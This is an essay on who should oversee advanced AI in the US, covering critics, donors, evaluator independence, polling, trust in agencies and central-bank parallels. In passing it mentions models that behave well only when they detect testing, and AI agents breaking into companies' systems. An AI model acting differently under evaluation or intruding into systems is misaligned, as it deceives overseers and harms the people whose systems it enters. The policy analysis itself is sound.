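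In June, Trump had already ordered a voluntary government review of the most advanced AI models before their release. He signed the order without a public ceremony, 17 months after revoking Biden's order on AI, according to PPC Land. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", as O'Brien (2026) reported. The administration seems to object to compulsory oversight, or to overseers it did not choose, rather than to all oversight.

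### Critics on the left

Left-wing critics share Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, published an attack on the industry the day before Amodei's essay appeared. The reprint, *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026), warns against "letting the people building AI decide how they’re governed". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should police itself. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was about to sell shares to the public.

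In an older form of the argument, the computer scientist Deborah Raji warned in 2023 that if the government required a licence to build advanced AI, only a few companies could get one. A $5 million audit would cost a start-up with $50 million in yearly revenue 10 per cent of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $50 billion only 0.01 per cent.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic supported, reserves its heaviest duties for companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. It places little burden on a start-up that sells an app built on somebody else's model. Exemptions help less when a rule limits the speed of progress, because the rule also slows the leader's closest rivals, and if every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays ahead. Amodei wrote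 that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was explaining why companies might agree to it, but a critic could quote the same words as an admission that it protects the leading companies.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains instead that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and military AI while executives get rich. Bode thinks the more serious danger is that America's public-interest regulators no longer function. Neither writer is hostile to oversight, and an independent agency with legal powers and a concern for present harms would answer much of their criticism. It would not satisfy Dragu (2026), whose article in the right-wing magazine *The New American*, *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, asks whether warnings about AI are "an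 excuse for global control". Readers who suspect that they are would think that giving the agency more power makes things worse.

### Populists who want stricter rules

Some of the best-known populists in American politics want stricter regulation of AI than AI companies do. *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America* (Lissner, 2026) lists the Republican senators Josh Hawley, Katie Britt and Marsha Blackburn among those demanding tougher rules against the president's wishes. Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, and Ron DeSantis, the conservative governor of Florida, oppose new data centres. The columnist Wooldridge writes that Sanders and Hawley "often seem interchangeable" on the threat from AI and the need to regulate it.

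They are much less alike when it comes to who should do the regulating.

| | Measures he has backed | Who would hold the power |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley | Compulsory federal tests before the release of advanced AI, and a right to sue AI companies for harm | The Department of Energy, judges and juries |
| Steve Bannon | A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it, and freedom for states to pass AI laws | State governments, with scientists and the public both able to keep the ban in place |
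| Bernie Sanders | A halt to new data centres until strong rules exist, a public stake in AI companies, and workers on company boards | Congress, the government as part-owner, and employees |

Hawley's plan comes closest to an expert oversight body. In September 2025 he and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to put them through a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers that released a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, so the testers would presumably be scientists with doctorates and security clearances. Hawley seems comfortable with powerful experts as long as they work for the government and companies have to submit to their tests. He and Blumenthal had earlier proposed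 the kind of licences that Raji worried about, so the left's accusation can apply to a populist's proposals too.

Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has said more about what AI development to ban than about who should enforce a ban. In October 2025 he signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Few people would expect Bannon to support giving scientists a say in lifting the ban, though they would also need public support. He also fought attempts to stop states from regulating AI. A new federal agency would be harder for him to accept, since he once made the "deconstruction of the administrative state" a goal of Trump's first term.

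Sanders trusts ownership and votes more than testing. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, reports that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a national moratorium on building data centres until there were strong regulations. Lissner notes that even fellow progressives rejected the moratorium. Sanders also proposed that the government hold equity in AI companies, which would give the public a claim on AI's profits that no testing institute offers. According to Fortune, Sacks, who had left his post as czar by June 2026, called this idea a "stupidity tax".

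These examples suggest that populists object to overseers who depend on the companies or whom nobody elected, rather than to AI oversight itself, although Hawley's testers would be unelected too. But three politicians are weak evidence about voters. Hawley's supporters may like him for other reasons, and none of the three has had to defend an agency after an unpopular decision. Their plans suggest that a body that has legal powers and reports directly to Congress could find populist defenders, but a private evaluator that works inside Anthropic by invitation would have more trouble finding them.

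### The donors

The claim that a few rich people pay for much AI safety work is largely true. They include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Most have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. The news-summary site Briefly traces the $1 billion figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who mapped the groups that study or campaign on catastrophic risks from AI.

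The figure covers research on the risks as well as campaigns about them. A grant to study how AI systems deceive their users does little to make voters dislike AI. The polls are also evidence against the charge that donors manufactured public distrust. Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2023, which would be strange if a campaign had spread distrust through left-wing groups, as alleged. When Lissner brought together more than 300 Americans to talk about foreign policy, they wanted to talk about AI, and they complained about electricity bills, jobs and their children's education. Moskovitz and Tallinn mainly fund research on other subjects.

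Sacks has better evidence for the claim that donors gained influence in Washington. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* is about the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Between 2019 and 2021, CSET received $97 million, nearly all of its funding, from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funders are Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Two senior CSET figures, Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan, joined the Biden administration in 2021. At about the same time, Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million.

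The Examiner's documents also show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked for the government, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his work, not Moskovitz. The foundation did have a slower and entirely legal kind of influence, because it had helped Buchanan build the expertise that made the government want him.

Policy fellowships have come closer to direct payment. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started with funding from Open Philanthropy, pays fellows to work on AI and other technologies in congressional offices and federal agencies. *Politico* reported in 2023 that some worked in offices drafting AI legislation. Such fellowships are common in Washington, and scientific societies have run them for decades. They give short-staffed offices people who understand the subject. They also let donors decide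 which subjects get this help, and voters who object to that have understood the arrangement correctly.

RAND, whose survey found strong public demand for AI oversight, has also taken money from Open Philanthropy, and Matheny became its president in 2022. Readers can judge the survey by its published questions and figures, as they can polls from campaign groups.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to warn the public about AI and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. But he argues that the claim that these warnings are a "psyop" comes largely from industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons for wanting AI left alone. Johnston also has a side, having founded a group that campaigns against AI companies' misconduct. Voters who dislike rich people's influence can find plenty of it in both camps.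 Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

### The same people in different jobs

Some of the movement between companies and government that Sacks complains about did happen. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, went to Anthropic in 2025, and so did Tarun Chhabra, who had handled technology policy on Biden's National Security Council. But people also move from companies into government, and under both parties. Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz. In November 2025, *The New York Times* counted more than 400 stakes that Sacks and his firm held in companies with ties to AI. He denied any conflict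 of interest.

The testers' careers overlap even more. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the research group from which METR grew, and became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Until then he was also a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors. Matheny was also a trustee until December 2023. Jade Leung, the new vice-chair of Britain's AI Security Institute, used to lead a policy team at OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

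These facts show that a small group of people who know each other well have held many of the important jobs in testing, funding and building advanced AI. They do not prove that anyone changed a decision to help an employer. An official who later joined a company may have had a motive to treat it leniently, but proof would require identifying a decision that was affected. The facts are therefore evidence of a risk of elite capture more than of the regulatory capture that Sacks first alleged.

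The usual defence is that hardly anyone else knows how to do the work. For example, a tester has to recognise when a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested, and most people with experience of that problem got it at an AI company or a closely related charity. This argument was strong in 2023, when the field was tiny. It weakens each year that governments don't train their own people, and Britain's institute, with more than a hundred technical staff, suggests that a government can build expertise if it pays for it. Many of those staff have probably also worked for AI companies, but they are now public employees.

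### How companies influence policy

The best-known study of industry influence on AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influence over which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying, ten mentioned the capture of academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The interviews show what informed people believe is happening, but they cannot measure how much a given meeting or grant changed a law.

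The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others. Sacks worries that rules will be too strict for small companies. The experts agree with him that companies have too much influence, but they mostly fear the outcome he wants.

In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, examined how the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was drafted. They reported that the big model developers had special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, access that most civil society groups lacked. Meta then refused to sign the finished code, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply written to suit the industry.

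The best reply to the claim that binding AI rules are a plot by large companies is that large companies have resisted them. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

Anthropic can't rely fully on that reply, because it took a middle position on SB 1047. It asked for changes and then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. One change it requested was to remove a new state office that would have overseen developers, and legislators removed it. Two years later the company was asking for stricter national law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed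 limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. A company that wanted only a lenient regulator would not obviously propose those measures, but they still come from an AI company, and Anthropic's critics on the left would like someone else to write the first draft.

### Evaluators who depend on the companies

The accusations have the most force when they concern access. Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's requirements for an evaluator, which include expertise and independence. An independent evaluator cannot hold shares in the company. METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

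METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the limits of the arrangement on 5 November. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

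That reason could be sincere, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research would be unlikely to make AI safer. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors, and readers can't tell which purpose mattered more in each case. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are a real safeguard, because an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to point out the gaps at the top of its report. The public can see how much is missing, but people still have to trust METR's account of what the missing evidence means, and voters who distrust experts are the least likely to do so.

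Gyges (2026) had already argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that it was not, because METR had too few staff, Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave METR, and the two organisations were too close. The evidence for closeness came from METR, which had disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those companies' staff. Gyges noted that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

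The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 on the minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, tested it for loopholes and found that its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore follow the standard while hoping for a job at the company under examination. The standard also doesn't require disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies. He also argued that AEF-1 can't deal with future access, since an evaluator who writes a harsh report may not get invited back. A standard can make evaluators disclose their interests, but giving them a right of access takes a law.

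The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit evaluator in the United States, reports that employees of OpenAI supplied 6 per cent of the organisation's revenue in 2025 and employees of Anthropic 32 per cent, all as donations with no conditions attached. Transluce received nothing directly from the companies, had carried out no paid evaluations, and refuses money that would give a donor control over its findings. Few organisations voluntarily publish such awkward figures. Still, nearly two-fifths of its income came from people who work for two companies it might have to criticise. Those employees probably hold much of their wealth in company shares, so a damaging report could leave them with less to donate.

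Evaluators from outside this circle can have conflicts too. Anthropic has also chosen Accenture, a consulting firm with no roots in effective altruism, but Accenture is a business partner that helps its clients use Anthropic's models. Anthropic's other choice, SecureBio, is a biosecurity non-profit that has received grants from Open Philanthropy. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

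Anthropic's proposed federal rules would deal with part of the problem. According to The Decoder, the largest developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system of ratings and assignments would stop them from shopping around for a lenient one. Assignment is the more important idea, because an evaluator the company didn't choose has less need to stay in its favour. If donations from employees count as financial ties, Transluce could not evaluate Anthropic, but if they don't, a company's staff could lawfully provide most of an evaluator's budget.

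### Republican opinion before and after 14 September

If party cues work on AI as they do in experiments on trade, Trump's posts should have made Republicans less worried about AI or less keen to regulate it. Testing this requires polls that asked Republicans the same question before and after 14 September. The five polls that Hendrix collected don't allow that comparison because each used different wording.

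Comparing them anyway gives different results depending on which poll is used. Only Fox's January poll was from before the posts. Compared with its Republican figure, AP-NORC's late-September poll suggests no change, *The Economist*'s October poll suggests a rise of five points, and the CBS poll suggests a fall of 13.

Navigator Research asked the same question in December 2025 and October 2026, and the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of AI rose by six points, to 66 per cent. Navigator's summary gives only the overall change, but a collapse in support among Republicans is very unlikely. If Republicans made up about two-fifths of the sample and their support fell by ten points, to the 61 per cent that Navigator found in October, everyone else's support must have risen by nearly 17 points to produce the overall increase. Republicans would then have been at 71 per cent in December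 and everyone else at about 53, even though Democrats were by that time at least as worried about AI as Republicans.

The same figures would easily fit a fall of three or four points. They would also fit a rise over the summer, when AI agents were breaking into companies' systems, followed by a drop after Trump's posts, because comparing December with October doesn't show what happened in between. Trump's posts clearly didn't end public interest in AI, since the share of Navigator's respondents who wanted the president and Congress to focus on it kept rising through October. But that increase is also for all respondents, and it could have come mostly from Democrats, whose candidates were attacking Trump over AI before the midterm elections.

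Even asking the same question again in identical wording could not isolate the effect of the posts. Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Trump's reply all came within about two weeks, and Republicans who changed their minds could have been responding to any of them. Trump also changed his message, calling the danger a hoax on 14 September and saying on 29 September that the companies should let outside evaluators in. CBS and AP-NORC finished their interviews before the second message, while *The Economist*'s pollster started after it. Only an experiment that randomly varied which message Republicans saw could separate the effects of the two.

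## Public trust in existing expert agencies

AI oversight bodies are too new and too little known for polls to show whether they can keep voters' trust through several changes of government. Older expert agencies in the United States have been through many such changes. A few have kept the trust of both parties' voters, while others have lost it among one party's voters and then among many of the other's.

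### The latest ratings

The National Weather Service is one of the most popular parts of the American government. *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,062 adults, conducted between 28 September and 4 October 2026, in which 72 per cent viewed the service favourably and 13 per cent unfavourably. Views of the service were positive across the political spectrum. For the Federal Reserve, the central bank, 48 per cent were favourable, 29 per cent unfavourable and 22 per cent not sure. Opinion was more divided on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, which 47 per cent viewed favourably and 39 per cent unfavourably.

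Pew did not ask about NASA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so the latest figures for these come from other polls. In an August 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,904 adults, 59 to 61 per cent had confidence in the FDA, the CDC and the National Institutes of Health, according to Medical Economics' *The trust gap between physicians and federal health agencies has doubled* (2026). In a September 2025 Gallup poll, 48 per cent said NASA was doing an excellent or good job, according to the radio station WJBC, and 25 per cent said the same of the EPA, according to Government Executive (2025).

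| Agency | Question and date | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service | Favourable opinion, autumn 2026 | 72% |
| Federal Reserve | Favourable opinion, autumn 2026 | 48% |
| CDC | Favourable opinion, autumn 2026 | 47% |
| FDA | Confidence in its public health information, August 2026 | about 60% |
| NASA | Excellent or good job, September 2025 | 48% |
| EPA | Excellent or good job, September 2025 | 25% |

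Agencies' scores in the table can be compared safely only within one poll. Gallup's question produces much lower scores because people with lukewarm views can answer "only fair". The CDC scored 31 per cent on it in 2025, about 60 per cent on Annenberg's question a year later and 47 per cent on Pew's. The FDA is not more popular than NASA, although the table seems to suggest it is. In Gallup's poll, NASA did far better than the CDC or the EPA. *Americans mostly like federal agencies, but there's a partisan gap* (Government Executive, 2024) reported that Pew's July 2024 survey ranked NASA second of 16 agencies, with favourable opinion 55 points higher than unfavourable.

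### The partisan gap before and after January 2025

Nearly every agency got new leaders at once when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. If trust depended on the president's party, it should have moved quickly in opposite directions among Democrats and Republicans, whereas trust that depended mainly on an agency's work should have changed slowly and in roughly the same direction for both.

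KFF, a non-profit health research organisation, asked people in September 2023 and April 2025 whether they trusted the CDC and the FDA for reliable information about vaccines. It reported that Republican trust in the CDC had risen by 11 points and Democratic trust had fallen by 18. WYDaily (2025), a Virginia news site, gives the FDA's figures. The table also includes the Department of Justice, which is not an expert agency, to show trust in an openly political department. Axios' *Got views on DOJ or ICE?* (2025) reported the department's ratings from Pew's surveys of July 2024 and August 2025.

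| | Democrats before | Republicans before | Gap before | Democrats after | Republicans after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 88% | 40% | 48 points | 70% | 51% | 19 points |
| FDA | 86% | 42% | 44 points | 67% | 52% | 15 points |
| Justice Department | 55% | 33% | 22 points | 28% | 51% | 23 points, reversed |

Trust in the health agencies followed the same pattern as trust in the Justice Department, but less sharply. Each party's supporters trusted the agencies more when their own president took office and less when he left. The partisan gap reversed only for the Justice Department, because Democrats had started with so much more trust in the health agencies that they still trusted them more than Republicans did in April.

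Between 2024 and 2025, the EPA's rating in Gallup's polls fell by 26 points among Democrats and rose by 10 among Republicans, while the CDC's fell by 31 and rose by 10. These voters' opinions of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the new health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, rather than of the president, might explain the change in the CDC's rating, but Kennedy doesn't run the EPA. The EPA's policies also changed, and a Democrat who wants strict pollution rules had reasons to think less of it. But few people follow an agency's decisions closely enough for these changes to explain swings of this size within a year.

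Trust fell much more among the losing party's supporters than it rose among the winning party's, as it did when Pew asked about confidence in the government to regulate AI. The CDC's overall Gallup rating therefore dropped from 40 per cent (Gallup, 2024) to 31 per cent. An agency could lose some trust this way at each change of president, unless the losing party's supporters fully regain their trust when their party wins again.

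The Weather Service is the exception. In August 2025, after the same change of president, 81 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans viewed it favourably, according to Pew figures in Latino Times' *Republicans’ Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound*. The government had been cutting its parent agency. NASA probably comes close. Axios' *Americans' ratings for key federal agencies plunge* (2025) reported a Gallup rating of 52 per cent among Democrats, four points above the national figure, so the Republican rating can't have been much lower.

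People seem to trust an agency somewhat more at first when their own party holds the presidency, but that trust is not guaranteed to last. In October 2026, Jones (2026) reported in *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year* that Gallup's ratings of the Defense, State and Justice Departments had reached new lows. Chalfant (2026) noted in *Cabinet agencies see declining Republican support, poll finds* that Republicans contributed to the decline even though their own president was in charge.

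### How the CDC lost Republicans and then Democrats

KFF found that in 2020, 90 per cent of Republicans trusted the CDC on the coronavirus, compared with 85 per cent of all Americans. By 2023, only about 40 per cent of Republicans trusted it on vaccines. The questions differed slightly, but a change of wording can't explain a drop of about 50 points.

Much of the fall happened under Trump, so the president's party can't explain all of it either. By September 2020 Republican trust was already down to about 60 per cent. The CDC had first told healthy people not to wear masks, then reversed that advice in April. Its defenders say the evidence had changed. In early September the CDC also banned many evictions, which to landlords looked like a health agency rewriting their contracts. Trump, meanwhile, publicly contradicted the CDC's director about masks and vaccines. These causes overlapped, so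 nobody can say how much of the lost trust came from the CDC's own actions and how much from Republicans following their president.

Kennedy's appointment offered a rare test of whether an expert agency can win back distrustful voters by getting a leader who shares their doubts. By April 2025, two months after he took office, 51 per cent of Republicans trusted the CDC on vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating all children from 17 to 11. CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* reports that 43 per cent of Republicans trusted the agency after the change. Among Democrats, trust was 55 per cent, down from 64 per cent in September. The partisan gap had shrunk from 48 points to 12, mostly because Democrats lost trust.

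Republicans' trust ended up within three points of its 2023 level. The new leadership therefore gained almost nothing with the voters it was supposed to reassure, and it lost a third of the Democrats who had trusted the CDC. Asked about such figures, a spokesman for the health department told Scientific American that trust had begun to decline before the current administration and that Kennedy was there to restore it. He is right that trust fell earlier among Republicans, but Annenberg's surveys show that the recent decline in general confidence came in 2025. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the centre's director, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, attributing that decline to Democrats and independents who lean towards them.

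Some of the damage reached agencies that Kennedy does not control. The de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, found that trust in state health agencies fell from 80 to 66 per cent between 2025 and 2026, and trust in local ones fell from 82 to 70 per cent. If people judge health agencies partly as a group, they may do the same with AI testers, and a scandal at one institute could harm another's reputation.

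### Results that people can check

The National Weather Service gives the public more chances to check its work than any other expert agency, because anyone can compare a forecast with the next day's weather. In September 2019, Trump said that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit Alabama, and the Weather Service's Birmingham office announced that it would not. The leaders of NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, later disowned the office's statement, but the hurricane did not hit Alabama, so voters could see who was right without having to decide which expert to believe. NASA has a similar advantage because people can see whether a rocket reaches orbit.

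Trust in doctors fits this explanation too. In Annenberg's August survey, 87 per cent of respondents were confident in their own doctor or nurse, nearly 30 points more than were confident in the federal agencies. Patients can see whether they get better and whether the doctor listens, even if they can't check most of what the doctor knows.

Visible results help build trust in an agency only if people can tell who caused them. People notice prices, but few can say how much of last year's inflation the Federal Reserve caused. The EPA has a worse problem because nobody can identify a particular asthma attack that cleaner air prevented.

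An AI oversight body resembles the EPA more than the Weather Service because it can help prevent the harms it warns about. Forecasters can't stop storms, so the public sees when their warnings were right. If a developer heeds a warning from AI testers, the harm doesn't happen and the warning can look wrong. Something similar happened with the millennium bug. Programmers spent years repairing date errors in computers, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

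Testers could still give the public more to check. They could publish dated predictions about what the next generation of models will be able to do, and report how many came true. They could also release the details of a flaw once the developer had fixed it, so that outside programmers could reproduce it on the old version. Most voters would never look, but journalists and rival experts would, and a distrustful voter might believe one of them. Neither approach works for tests with classified results, which include the National Security Agency's assessments of AI models' hacking abilities. A good record of prediction would also show only that the agency understood the technology, not that it had prevented a disaster.

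### Narrow tasks and few orders

Central bankers often defend their power by pointing to its limits. *Constituent power and its institutions*, an article on democratic theory, quotes the European Central Bank describing its clearly defined mandate as the heart of a "contract" with the people, but doubts the claim. IESE, a Spanish business school, warns that central banks that take on climate change or inequality invite accusations of overreach. The CDC's eviction ban is an American example of the same risk.

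An agency's popularity depends more on whether people agree with its task than on how narrow the task is. Almost everyone wants to know if a hurricane is coming, but Americans disagree bitterly about deporting immigrants. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Internal Revenue Service both have narrow tasks, yet they were the two least popular agencies in Pew's 2026 survey. Views of ICE were also deeply polarised in 2025. NASA studies the Earth's climate as well as launching rockets, and both parties like it.

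AI oversight could have a narrow task that most people agree with, such as testing whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon. But many voters also want it to protect jobs and children, and an agency that takes on all of this will have to make decisions that divide the political parties. Separate bodies for weapons testing and consumer protection would reduce this conflict.

The Weather Service may also be popular because it gives few orders. It warns people of a storm, and mayors and governors decide whether to evacuate. If the storm turns away, residents who evacuated unnecessarily can blame a politician. In Pew's 2026 survey, the Postal Service, which gives almost nobody orders, had a 68 per cent favourable rating, compared with 37 per cent for the Internal Revenue Service, which makes people pay taxes.

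The pandemic is evidence against this explanation. The FDA decided which vaccines companies could sell but never told anyone to wear a mask or stay at home, while the CDC gave advice on both and issued some orders. Yet in a 2023 KFF survey, Republicans trusted the two agencies almost equally, with 42 per cent trusting the FDA and 40 per cent the CDC. The comparison is imperfect because KFF asked about vaccines, on which the agencies had similar roles. However, state and local officials issued most of the orders that closed schools and restaurants, and people now trust state and local health agencies more than the CDC.

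An AI body could easily avoid giving orders to individuals, since its orders would go to a few large companies, which might even be popular. But people could still experience its decisions as orders if it withdrew a chatbot that millions of them used at work or talked to every evening. If the body followed the Weather Service's example, its testers would publish their finding and a minister would decide what to do about it. This would also suit voters who want experts to inspect but not to be in charge. However, the process would be slower, and the minister might ignore the finding.

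### Distance from party conflict

Agencies that stay out of party politics keep trust across parties, but this explanation is nearly circular unless agencies can stay out through their own conduct. The CDC's experience suggests that they can't always do so. It began 2020 with the trust of nine in ten Republicans and could not have avoided the pandemic. The parties then took opposite sides on masks, closures and vaccines, so anything the CDC said on these issues helped one of them.

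The Weather Service's position has been easier, since both parties want warnings about tornadoes. It also avoids part of the argument about climate change by concentrating on short-term forecasts. NASA benefits from spaceflight, which both parties can be proud of, though its climate research could have made it as divisive as the EPA. Both agencies still do work with political consequences, but each seems to have a main product that supporters of both parties use or enjoy, which gives people something else to think about when a politician attacks the agency.

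Of the four explanations, this one is the least promising for an AI body, because the president has already called the danger of AI a hoax and the parties have diverged on how fast it should develop. An agency could avoid campaigning for laws and publish results that embarrass each side's favourite companies, but it could not stop a presidential candidate from making it an issue.

The Weather Service's popularity fits all four explanations, so it can't show which of them matters. Across the six agencies, the ratings best fit the explanations based on checkable results and agreement about the task. Six cases are very few for testing four explanations, and an agency's history and the quality of its work also affect its reputation.

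### Central banks under populist governments

Central banks are the most important case of politicians giving real power to unelected experts. The economic argument for doing so is that people have little reason to believe politicians who promise to keep inflation low. Before an election, a government would like low interest rates, which make borrowing cheaper and create jobs for a while. Businesses and workers know this, so they expect prices to rise and ask for higher prices and wages in advance. The country then gets inflation but few extra jobs. Putting someone else in charge of interest rates, preferably someone who dislikes inflation more than politicians do, makes the promise credible.

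Governments face a similar temptation with AI. They may want the growth, the investment and the lead over China before the next election, while the worst effects of a dangerous model could come later. But this argument is about results, so a voter who thinks experts are part of the elite can accept all of it and still question who chose them.

Most central banks are now legally independent, and populist governments rarely change the law. Gavin and Manger (2023), in *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, asked whether they need to. They modelled a government, a central bank and the financial markets as engaged in a form of crisis bargaining, a framework political scientists more often use to study threats between countries. A government that publicly attacks its central bank risks scaring investors. A populist government willing to take that risk can often get the bank to give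 way without changing its legal status.

To test the model, they used machine learning to classify over 9,000 Economist Intelligence Unit country reports and identify public political pressure on central banks. Populists were more likely than other governments to apply such pressure, unless financial markets constrained them. Interest rates fell and inflation rose after populist pressure, but not after pressure from other governments. Central Banking's *Populists can pressure central banks to cut rates, paper finds* puts the effect on rates at 0.3 percentage points for the most populist governments. This is a modest concession, slightly more than the quarter-point by which central banks usually move rates, but the law was supposed to prevent any concession to political pressure.

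Other research supports the first half of this result. In *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, Binder (2024) found that political pressure was about twice as common under populist leaders as under others between 2010 and early 2019, although she had data on leaders' populism for only 32 central banks. In *Populism and Central Bank Independence*, Thies (2022) measured legal independence and how often governors lose their jobs, and concluded that contemporary populism is not a direct threat to independence. These findings can both be true if populists leave the law and the governor in place and get lower interest rates anyway.

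Counting public attacks can also mislead, because a government has no need to attack a bank it already controls. Turkey replaced its central bank governor six times in the six years up to 2024. The International Economic Association's *Silence is golden* reports that public criticism of the bank declined as it became less independent. When the bank later raised interest rates by 40 percentage points in eight months, foreign investors still hesitated to return.

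Governments can most easily get round legal protections for an agency's independence through appointments. Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues, in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, found that the choice of central bank governors has become more political since the 1980s, especially after major reforms meant to keep politics out. In a study for the International Monetary Fund of 132 changes of governor in 28 economies since 2000, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) found that inflation was higher and less stable under governors appointed for political reasons. A law that makes the head of an AI agency hard to dismiss could likewise lead a president to take more care to appoint someone loyal.

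These studies did not measure whether voters accept central banks. For AI oversight, they mainly show who defends an expert body under attack. When a government bullies its central bank, investors can punish it within hours by selling its currency and bonds. The American AI testing centre lost two directors in 2026, and there is no market where anyone could have objected. The centre's closest equivalent to investors is AI companies, and some of them might welcome a weaker tester.

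Even the Federal Reserve has needed more than the markets to protect its independence. Trump spent a year demanding faster interest-rate cuts. The Economist's *Central bank independence at risk* describes an escalation on 11 January 2026, when Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, revealed that the Justice Department had subpoenaed the Fed. Trump had also tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, and that dispute went to the Supreme Court.

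### *Trump v. Slaughter* and an AI commission

Americans who want an independent regulator have traditionally asked Congress for a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. On 29 June 2026, the Court overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without giving a reason the law allowed.

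In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. The decision holds that an agency uses executive power whenever it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, including when it issues binding rules, decides cases or sues companies. Roberts also argued, in a passage quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, that only officials whom the president can dismiss are accountable to the president, and through the president to the people.

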